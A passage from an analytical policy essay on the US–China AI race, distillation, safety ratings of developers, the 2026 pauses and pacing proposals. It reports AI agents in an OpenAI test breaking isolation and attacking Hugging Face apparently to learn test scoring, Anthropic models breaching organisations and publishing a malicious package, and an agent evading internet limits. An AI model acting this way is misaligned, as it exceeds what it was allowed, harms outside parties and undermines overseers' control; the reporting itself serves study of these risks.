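| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
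| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 145.3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

Epoch AI labels the first three training figures speculative. If they are roughly right, xAI used more than seven times as much computing power as OpenAI and produced a weaker model. Moonshot's model came within five points of GPT-5 with about a sixteenth of the computing power, although Moonshot released it three months after GPT-5.

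xAI is the developer that best fits Karnofsky's concern about resources. In September 2026, Epoch AI ranked its Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts. Owning the largest single site does not mean having the most computing power in total, and xAI has not turned its sites into a lasting lead. But a government that worried about a poorly rated developer with enormous resources would not have to look abroad.

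### How far behind Chinese models are

For each day since 2023, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and measures how long it has been since the best American model scored no higher, counting scores within one point as equal. Chinese models have been seven months behind on average, and the gap has ranged from four to 14 months. The data end in December 2025, when no Chinese model had yet surpassed OpenAI's o3, released eight months earlier.

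Epoch AI separately reports that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been an average of four months behind the best closed models since January 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, so this figure and the seven-month average largely describe the same developers, but over different periods. The seven-month average includes the long gap of 2023 and early 2024, before any Chinese model had surpassed GPT-4.

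The four-month figure may understate the gap. Open-weight models were also about eight ECI points behind, and Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, eight points is almost seven months of progress. The two measures can differ because the frontier rises in jumps as developers release new models. If an American developer releases a much better model today, its rivals are immediately many points behind, even though the frontier passed them only recently.

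Some skills are spreading faster than others. The UK AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models perform as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025. A system that finds weaknesses in software can do harm without being the best at anything else, so the gap in cyber skills may matter more than the gap in general ability.

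Other measures make China look almost level. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, down from at least 17.5 percentage points in May 2023. War on the Rocks notes that this figure comes from Arena, a website that ranks models by which answers its users prefer. Users who ask ordinary questions may barely notice that one model is much better at difficult work.

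Rankings can also change within weeks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, the company's own tests showed the model beating Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world. By mid-September it was ninth, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In late November, the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, though a change in how the company calculates the index accounts for some of the difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that the gap between Chinese and US models could grow to about nine months, from between three and six.

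All these comparisons use public models. Lennart Heim, an AI policy researcher, told Time that "the best metrics are the numbers we don't have". ChinaTalk's analysis adds about two months to the American lead because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. The two months are the author's personal estimate and would make the average gap about nine months.

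### Why a slower leader may slow its followers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states allows. This assumes that Chinese developers would keep up their speed if American ones slowed down. ChinaTalk disputes that assumption, arguing that Chinese developers progress partly by "drafting", or following close behind American developers, which takes less effort than leading.

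The best-known kind of drafting is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. American developers now spend more than half their computing power on methods related to reinforcement learning, in which a model finds solutions by trial and error. Copying the results is much cheaper. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* gives the example of DeepSeek, which trained a small model on 800,000 examples produced by its most powerful model. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

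Followers can also benefit from the leader's work by waiting a few months to buy the same training data far more cheaply, adopting methods the leader has already shown to work, or stealing secrets. Even learning that something is possible can help them. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

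IFP calculates that a 16-fold advantage in computing power should put American laboratories about 13 months ahead of Chinese ones, based on how capability has grown with computing power in the past. It estimates that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch AI observes.

A 16-to-1 advantage in computing power is four doublings, so each doubling is worth about 3.25 months in this calculation. If American laboratories gave up half their computing power, the ratio would fall to 8 to 1 and their lead would shrink from 13 months to almost ten. They would be about five months ahead if distillation still recovered half of that lead, but only about three months ahead if it still recovered 6.5 months. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power would shrink the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it.

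Holding back finished models would work differently. Suppose American developers tested each model for an extra six months before releasing it. Chinese developers would then have to wait six months longer for each new model to learn from. If learning from American models speeds them up by about six months, the gap might hardly change. It could even widen if American developers kept improving their unreleased models in the meantime, but then the delay would not slow the growth of the most dangerous capabilities.

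A slowdown would take time to affect the followers. A laboratory that is seven months behind still has seven months of released American advances to learn from, so it can keep using them until it has nearly caught up, but overtaking is harder. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, he reportedly said that distillation could keep closing the gap but would make getting ahead difficult.

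IFP's estimate of how much of China's progress comes from drafting is very uncertain, because IFP had little evidence to calibrate it and the result changes greatly with the assumptions. In the table, the effect attributed to drafting is the lead that computing power alone should give the United States minus the lead it actually has.

| Assumptions | Lead from computing power | Actual lead | Left for drafting |
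|---|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1, with each doubling worth 3.25 months | 13 months | 7 months | 6 months |
| The same, but unreleased models add two months to the actual lead | 13 months | 9 months | 4 months |
| The national ratio of about 5 to 1 | 8 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 16 to 1, with effective computing power growing fourfold a year | 24 months | 7 months | 17 months |

The last row uses the growth rate from Carl Shulman's warning about head starts. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which also implies a longer lead than IFP calculates. If drafting is worth only a month, Chinese developers are nearly independent and an American slowdown would soon use up the lead. They could hardly keep advancing on their own if it is worth 17 months.

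Chinese developers may also use their chips more efficiently, in which case copying would explain less of their progress. ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency accounts for much, and cites Epoch AI's Anson Ho, who sees little reason why laboratories with few chips would discover better methods faster than those that can run many more experiments. Still, DeepSeek has found important ways to save computing power, which American developers could adopt too. Kimi K2 Thinking's score does not show whether Moonshot achieved it through efficiency or copying.

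### The attempt to stop distillation

Most figures on distillation come from American companies that compete with the ones they accuse. In early 2026, Anthropic said it had found more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and blamed DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax (Wildeford and Bearman, *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*). In September, Anthropic reported nearly 200 million more exchanges and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba. China denies that its developers extract capabilities from American models, and Moonshot says that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture.

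Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to detect customers who are copying the models. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has cut the data these customers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its own testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. Nobody independent appears to have checked either figure, and Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around its safeguards.

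There is some outside evidence that the measures work. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5 partly because of these measures (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, Reuters report in The Business Times). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation makes it harder for developers to refine existing models, while losing computing power mainly hurts the training of new flagships (*US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models*, 2026).

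But some of what distillers want is difficult to hide. A customer who uses Claude to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and a Chinese lab can train on those actions without seeing the reasoning behind them. ChinaTalk also describes a grey market in which foreign intermediaries resell access to Claude, and some of them sell their users' conversations as training data.

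Preventing drafting would also weaken the case for slowing down alone. IFP's figures suggest that if American companies stopped all drafting, their lead could grow from about seven months to 13. But Chinese developers would then no longer depend on American progress, so an American slowdown would not slow them. Each month of it would use up a full month of the lead, more than it would while drafting continued.

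### Whether fear of China outruns the evidence

Zilan Qian, a researcher at GovAI, asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could slow down. Nobody gave her a clear answer. She argues that measurements have consistently shown China behind, but that Americans keep finding other reasons to think China is about to win, mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities.

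China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and more power would not replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Qian disputes the view that China's surveillance system will give its developers better data, arguing that developers in both countries train on much the same internet, only about 1.1% of which is in Chinese, and that recent progress depends more on specialised data that Chinese companies still buy from abroad.

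Qian finds the fear that talent is flowing back to China equally weak. Of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. At the end of that year, DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. Others worry that China will win by spreading AI through its economy, even if its models are worse. Qian considers this a separate competition that does not decide who builds the most capable systems.

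Her argument is strong against the claim that China is already pulling ahead, but weaker against the claim that China could become dangerous while still behind, because she doesn't specify how small a gap would be unsafe. Those who warn about China may also have their own interests. 80,000 Hours points out that David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, pushed to loosen restrictions on Nvidia's sales abroad while saying that every month of the American lead mattered.

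### Why a lead of several months may not be enough

A reckless developer can cause a catastrophe even while trailing its competitors, if it builds a dangerous enough system. If it is six months behind, it can build such a system six months after the leader can, and careful developers would have to use those months to strengthen the world's defences. Elon Musk predicted in June 2026 that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027, and Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, replied that it would not take that long.

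Open-weight models increase the risk from less careful developers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but once a developer publishes the weights, it cannot recall them, and users can train the safeguards away. Anthropic gives this as one reason for fighting distillation, saying that Chinese developers were releasing near-frontier models without guardrails against misuse. By publishing weights, even a developer that trails by several months could put dangerous capabilities in the hands of people whom no government can find.

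The gap also seems to be smallest in agentic coding, in which an AI system writes and tests software largely by itself. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese developers have followed the leaders most closely in this area. The gap seems to matter most there because such a system can attack computers and help build its own successor. If AI begins to speed up AI research, a leader could pull away quickly, but a follower that stole the leader's model weights would erase the lead at once.

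China could also concentrate its resources. The AI Futures Project projected that the United States would still be ahead in 2027 even if China pooled almost all its computing power while American companies stayed mostly separate. In the longer run, American restrictions may help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers by forcing customers to use their products. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical for showing whether Chinese chips can support long training runs.

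Anthropic has argued that powerful AI could let governments repress their citizens on an unprecedented scale and could change the balance of power among nations. This warning is more about malicious use by a state than about recklessness, and it comes from a company that benefits when its government holds back Chinese competitors.

Karnofsky's condition for containment gives a rough limit on how much defence each unit of harm can require before containment fails. If we measure resources by computing power and count all the leading American laboratories as careful and all the Chinese ones as dangerous, a 16-fold advantage is enough as long as containing one unit of harm takes no more than 16 units of defence. At the national ratio, the limit is about five. Both limits fall if some of the American laboratories count as dangerous.

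### How careful the developers are

The broadest recent comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026). Seven reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. A score of 4 is an A. The last column covers what the companies do to prevent AI from escaping human control or causing a similar disaster.

| Developer | Country | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety |
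|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | C+ | 2.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | United States | C | 2.28 | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | United States | C | 2.01 | D |
| Meta | United States | D+ | 1.32 | F |
| Z.ai | China | D− | 0.88 | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D− | 0.87 | F |
| xAI | United States | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | France | F | 0.33 | F |

American companies average 1.78 and Chinese companies 0.74, a difference of about one point. The difference between Anthropic and xAI is twice as large. The institute concludes that inadequate safety is "a global problem, not a regional one". The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had found a clear divide between the top three companies and the rest. Since then, the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek have fallen, while Meta's has risen.

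The grades partly measure openness. Companies gain credit for publishing safety frameworks and for answering the institute's survey, which Z.ai answered and the other two Chinese companies did not. A company that takes precautions privately will therefore look less careful than it is, and one with impressive documents may look more careful. The reviewers attributed the Chinese companies' ratings on safety frameworks largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own efforts. The index also omits Moonshot, whose Kimi models were the strongest in China for much of 2026.

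The highest-rated companies' lead in safety may be shrinking. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers found the top four, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. Their ratings show only that they are more careful than other companies, since none scored above D+ for existential safety.

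### When careful developers lose control

In 2026, AI agents belonging to the same four companies reached real computer systems without permission. The most serious known case began in July, during an OpenAI test of hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test would be scored.

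In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. In one case, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic ordered these attacks, which were accidents of the kind Karnofsky calls action risk, although they fell far short of a catastrophe.

The incidents do not prove that these companies are less careful than their rivals. The companies have some of the most capable agents, run many tests and disclose more of what goes wrong. A developer that looked for such behaviour less often, or did not disclose it, would have a cleaner public record. Still, a good rating did not prevent the accidents, and the institute had finished collecting its evidence before OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their accidents.

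This weakens the case for force even if the ratings put developers in the right order. Suppose a poorly rated developer's next system has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A government destroys the project, but a few months later a better-rated developer builds a similar system with a 15% chance. The attack reduced the risk by only a quarter, even though it worked perfectly, so *s* in the decision rule for intervention would be at most 0.25. Stopping the worst developer helps much more if the next one is really safe, or if all of them stop.

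### Who counts as dangerous to whom

American policy has increasingly treated China as the dangerous side. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces how officials came to believe China might misuse AI and exploit reaching AGI first, and how this view led to the export controls of October 2022. But Kyle Chan told a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers put more emphasis on efficient models, wide adoption and robots than on building AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building it.

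The Chinese government may see American developers as the dangerous ones. The United States has the most powerful models and most of the chips, and its leading developers want to keep their advantage over authoritarian states as large as possible. In September 2026, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help people find and weaponize weaknesses in computer systems. The Future of Life Institute lends support to his concern, reporting that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across nearly every major operating system and browser.

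American developers' work with the military adds to this impression. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all used to ban military uses of their models, but have since reversed those policies and sought defence partnerships. Anthropic still sets limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but the institute's reviewers criticised its military work. The American government also accuses Chinese companies of having military ties, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

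Chen also worries that AI could threaten China's political system by helping people spread rumours, which many people outside China would not consider a danger to humanity. Many people in China, however, would not consider an American lead a safeguard, and a Chinese official could apply Karnofsky's reasoning to the United States. American developers are ahead, they have weakened their promises to pause, and their agents have attacked real companies. If the official concluded that milder measures had failed, they could justify sabotaging an American project with the same argument that might lead Washington to sabotage a Chinese one.

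## What developers and governments have done

Careful developers that feared being overtaken have mostly kept building, made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do, and asked governments for rules and export controls. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed some of their work. Governments have restricted chip sales and, for almost three weeks, access to two American models. As of early December 2026, there is no public evidence that any government has attacked or sabotaged another country's AI project to stop it.

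### Promises about rivals

OpenAI's 2018 charter covers the case in which the developer that pulls ahead is careful. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. A typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a friendly merger of this kind lowers the risk of disaster. But OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a competitor was both careful and close to building AGI, and it has never publicly done so.

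OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards the company requires for dangerous capabilities. Since 2025, it has let OpenAI adjust those requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI's safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

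One careless release is enough to make this clause relevant. If each of five rivals had an independent 10% chance of a careless release in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 41%. If other developers have similar clauses, one company's lapse can weaken safeguards across the industry.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), its framework for managing catastrophic risks, also had an escape clause from the start. As GovAI recounts, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. This closely matches the situation in Karnofsky's claim, but Anthropic's planned response was to take more risk itself, which Karnofsky had treated as a last resort. The second version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in less extreme cases, when another developer was about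 to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then also press the US government to regulate.

### When Anthropic would still pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic said it would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy dropped that commitment. The policy now separates the safeguards Anthropic will maintain whatever its competitors do from stronger ones it recommends for the whole industry. Protection against states stealing its model weights, for example, is now only a recommendation.

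| Situation | What Anthropic undertakes to do |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Adopt stronger safeguards, delaying its models if necessary |
| It has no clear lead, but competitors adopt stronger safeguards | Adopt similar ones |
| It has no clear lead, and competitors do not | Keep its existing safeguards, publish risk assessments and pursue non-binding safety goals |

Dario Amodei wrote in November that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If so, Anthropic will seldom have a clear lead, and whether it pauses will usually depend on its competitors. Several evenly matched companies with this policy could all think the next model was too dangerous and be willing to stop together, yet none would be obliged to stop first.

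Anthropic justifies its new policy by arguing that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the careful ones will lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable systems. It adds that the old policy gave it an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

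Karnofsky, who led the work on the new policy, argues that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely and will regret some of them, as the AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). Mowshowitz also understands Karnofsky to mean that Anthropic should not slow down merely because it can't prevent the theft of its weights, even once its AI can greatly accelerate AI research. That is a marked change from Karnofsky's 2022 scenario, in which protecting the weights was one of the careful company's main tasks. If a company continues because it fears a less careful rival, but can't protect its weights, that rival may end up with them.

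GovAI's reviewers, Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, think that dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argue that a pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously, and might have prompted them to act. Anthropic will not have the same effect by publishing a report in which it calls the risk too high but defends deployment. They also argue that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. Still, they came to view the update more favourably, partly because they had never thought a pause likely and preferred an honest policy to a promise that Anthropic would not keep.

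Mowshowitz objects more strongly. The previous version allowed weaker safeguards only if another developer was already creating a serious risk to which Anthropic would add little. Under the new one, Anthropic can be the first to cross a dangerous threshold. He thinks the company broke promises that people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for companies and governments to trust one another when they need to coordinate. He says that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost, he would publicly admit he had been wrong about the company.

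### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic held back one model while it was ahead. In April 2026, it announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for a broad release. Only selected organisations would get access, to find and fix weaknesses in their software. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) describes this arrangement, called Project Glasswing, as a way to give them time to strengthen their defences. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Project Glasswing is the closest real example of phase 2 in Karnofsky's scenario, in which the careful company uses its AI to make the world harder to attack before others catch up.

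At the launch, Anthropic said that more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found were still unpatched. Finding a flaw does little good until users install the fix. If half of the remaining vulnerable computers receive it every two months, about 18% are still exposed after five months. A small hospital or water company without access to Mythos depends on its suppliers to issue fixes and on its own staff to install them.

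Anthropic's head start over OpenAI with Mythos Preview lasted roughly five months. In September, OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the highest level of cyber capability in its framework, though the public version refuses advanced hacking requests. Anthropic had released a related model, Claude Fable 5, in June, with extra safeguards for public use. At their usual lag in cyber skills, Chinese open-weight models would have caught up with Mythos Preview between August and November, unless its restricted release slowed them by leaving them less to copy.

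The project is one of the milder responses and needed no coercion. But only a developer in the lead can give defenders a head start. If a reckless company had built such a model first, Anthropic would have had nothing comparable to offer defenders.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused training twice after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. In August, it announced a two-week pause in training that used reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until the end of the month. In September, after an agent in training got around the limits on its internet access, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own accidents.

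In these cases, the companies were responding to action risk. They stopped because of what their own systems had done, without waiting for their competitors. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) describes the September pause as having "a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for weeks without collapsing, but not that it could stop for a year, which is closer to what many safety researchers want.

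OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, admitted in September that the industry's safety policies had focused mainly on finished models and not enough on what happens during development. The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that OpenAI now writes a safety case, a structured argument that the work is safe enough, before any reinforcement-learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. Altman also said that no competitive pressure on American companies should justify recklessness. That principle is stricter than the clause that lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards when a rival behaves badly.

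### The case for pacing

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities enough for safety work to keep up. An open letter promoted the idea in July, and Amodei (2026) later adopted it on behalf of Anthropic in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thought calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Today's models can deceive people and attack computers, so researchers have far more to study.

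Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which showed him what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could use a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

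He proposed that companies give independent evaluators nearly as much access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators straight away. A conditional promise to pause lacks verification, and a company can't match its rivals' restraint if it can't see what they are doing.

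Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models become critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk. But in November he wrote that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If Chinese developers kept up their speed, a one-year slowdown would use up even a 12-month lead. He therefore wants to keep export controls while pursuing coordination with China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, however, argues that a slowdown by the leader would also slow its followers, and concludes that the United States could regulate without necessarily reaching an agreement with China.

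Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported Amodei's proposal. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, also supported it, provided that a handful of organisations could not control the process, as Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) reports. But antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and an agreement to build AI more slowly could be seen as doing that. According to Infobae, OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a joint pause would break the law. Altman said that companies need not wait for an exemption to begin making their own work safer. By November, lawyers were advising on the problem, as in Seul, Kully and Serafino's *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (2026).

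### Amodei's proposed law

On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for legislation. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out his five principles, which would apply only to frontier companies:

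1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally, as well as before they release it.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers examine the models, and regulators can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk.
3. Independent evaluators work inside every frontier company.
4. Companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a much more capable model to improve future ones, except for safety work. A qualified agency can extend the wait.
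5. Regulators can stop companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

The proposal is a form of regulation, but it would also give the government power to force a shutdown. The government could legally stop a training run at a reckless American developer, or at Anthropic. The law would not cover foreign developers, so for them Amodei proposes tighter chip controls and limits on China's remote use of data centres. He does not propose sabotage or military threats.

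Anthropic also acted alone. It delayed the main training of its next model from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it could last longer. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research continues, that dozens of technical staff have moved to safety and related work, and that more than 100 others will follow. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to make future models more capable.

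In December, the forecaster Eli Lifland, who had given Karnofsky's careful company a 25% chance of avoiding catastrophe, estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) assumed that the waiting periods started in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
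|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days, required by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days, if kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. In the same model, the six-week training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Even the legal waiting period would provide less than half the year that Amodei hopes for. So far, Anthropic's delay does not look like the extended and costly pause that would change Mowshowitz's mind. Its competitors did not stop either. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

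### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI published its own proposal on the same day. OpenAI wants to limit how far AI may exceed human intelligence, though the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. Developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each in a series of capability thresholds. To pass the first, they would mainly have to show that people could still monitor the model. OpenAI wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrendered human control.

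It suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. If *N* is the number of words in a test and *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*<sub>N</sub>)^(−1/*N*).

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives them a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better. (In practice, developers use fragments of words.)

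OpenAI has decided to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. A shared measure would help companies check that none of them was racing ahead. But perplexity depends on the test text and on how the model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. A developer could also use reinforcement learning to teach a model to hack without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI would use other evaluations, which would have to catch such dangers.

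OpenAI complained that it makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. Anthropic had used the same problem to justify dropping its promise to pause. Both companies now want shared thresholds, but neither has proposed where to set them. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that getting all the frontier developers to agree on a method would be hard.

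### Too little, or too much

Lifland supports most of Amodei's principles but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. He would resume only if talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing, while trying to slow China down. Like Karnofsky, he would act against a rival only after cooperation had failed, whereas Amodei would maintain the pressure on China from the start.

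Mowshowitz doubts that risk assessments and tests will restrain a company that wants to get around them. He also reports that companies have not given their embedded evaluators all the access the companies promised, partly to protect trade secrets. He asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined it. The answer would show how much of Amodei's opposition comes from fear of China and how much from a belief that companies can build powerful AI safely.

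Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further and have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video company Argil, argues that the regulator is the weak point of Amodei's plan, because Amodei wrote at length about controlling AI but didn't discuss how to control the officials who could shut it down. He also thinks rules that only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition.

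### What governments have used so far

Governments have taken both cooperative and coercive steps, but the coercive ones have restricted access to chips and models without using force.

| Measure | Date | Step on the ladder | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American export controls on advanced chips | Since October 2022 | Denial of inputs | Mainly Chinese developers |
| American order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Regulation, with the effect of a temporary shutdown | Anthropic |
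| European powers to restrict or recall models | Since August 2026 | Regulation | Companies that offer models in the European Union |
| White House accord | September 2026 | Cooperation | Six American companies |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | September 2026 | Cooperation | The two governments |

The June order came closest to a forced shutdown. On 12 June, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department required it to get a licence before any foreigner could use them, even inside the United States. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) explains that a government partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic disabled both models worldwide and called the order disproportionate, as Stanciuc reports in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s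 top models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. It also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at first, and OpenAI complied.

This shows that a government can act within days against a company in its own territory, and how easily it can target the wrong one. Anthropic has the best rating in the Future of Life Institute's index, and it said the order was based on a misunderstanding. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk, a term normally used for companies linked to foreign adversaries, and a federal judge later suspended the designation. The June order restricted the use of finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones, so it would have done little about a system that was dangerous while still inside the company.

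Export controls are the main measure a government has used against foreign developers, and careful developers have encouraged them. When the Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the American frontier in early 2025, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the company's success made the controls even more important. Anthropic still treats them as the main way to keep democracies ahead. But American policy has wavered. In 2025, the government first stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, then allowed the sales in return for a share of the revenue. That December, President Donald Trump said he would also permit sales of the more powerful H200.

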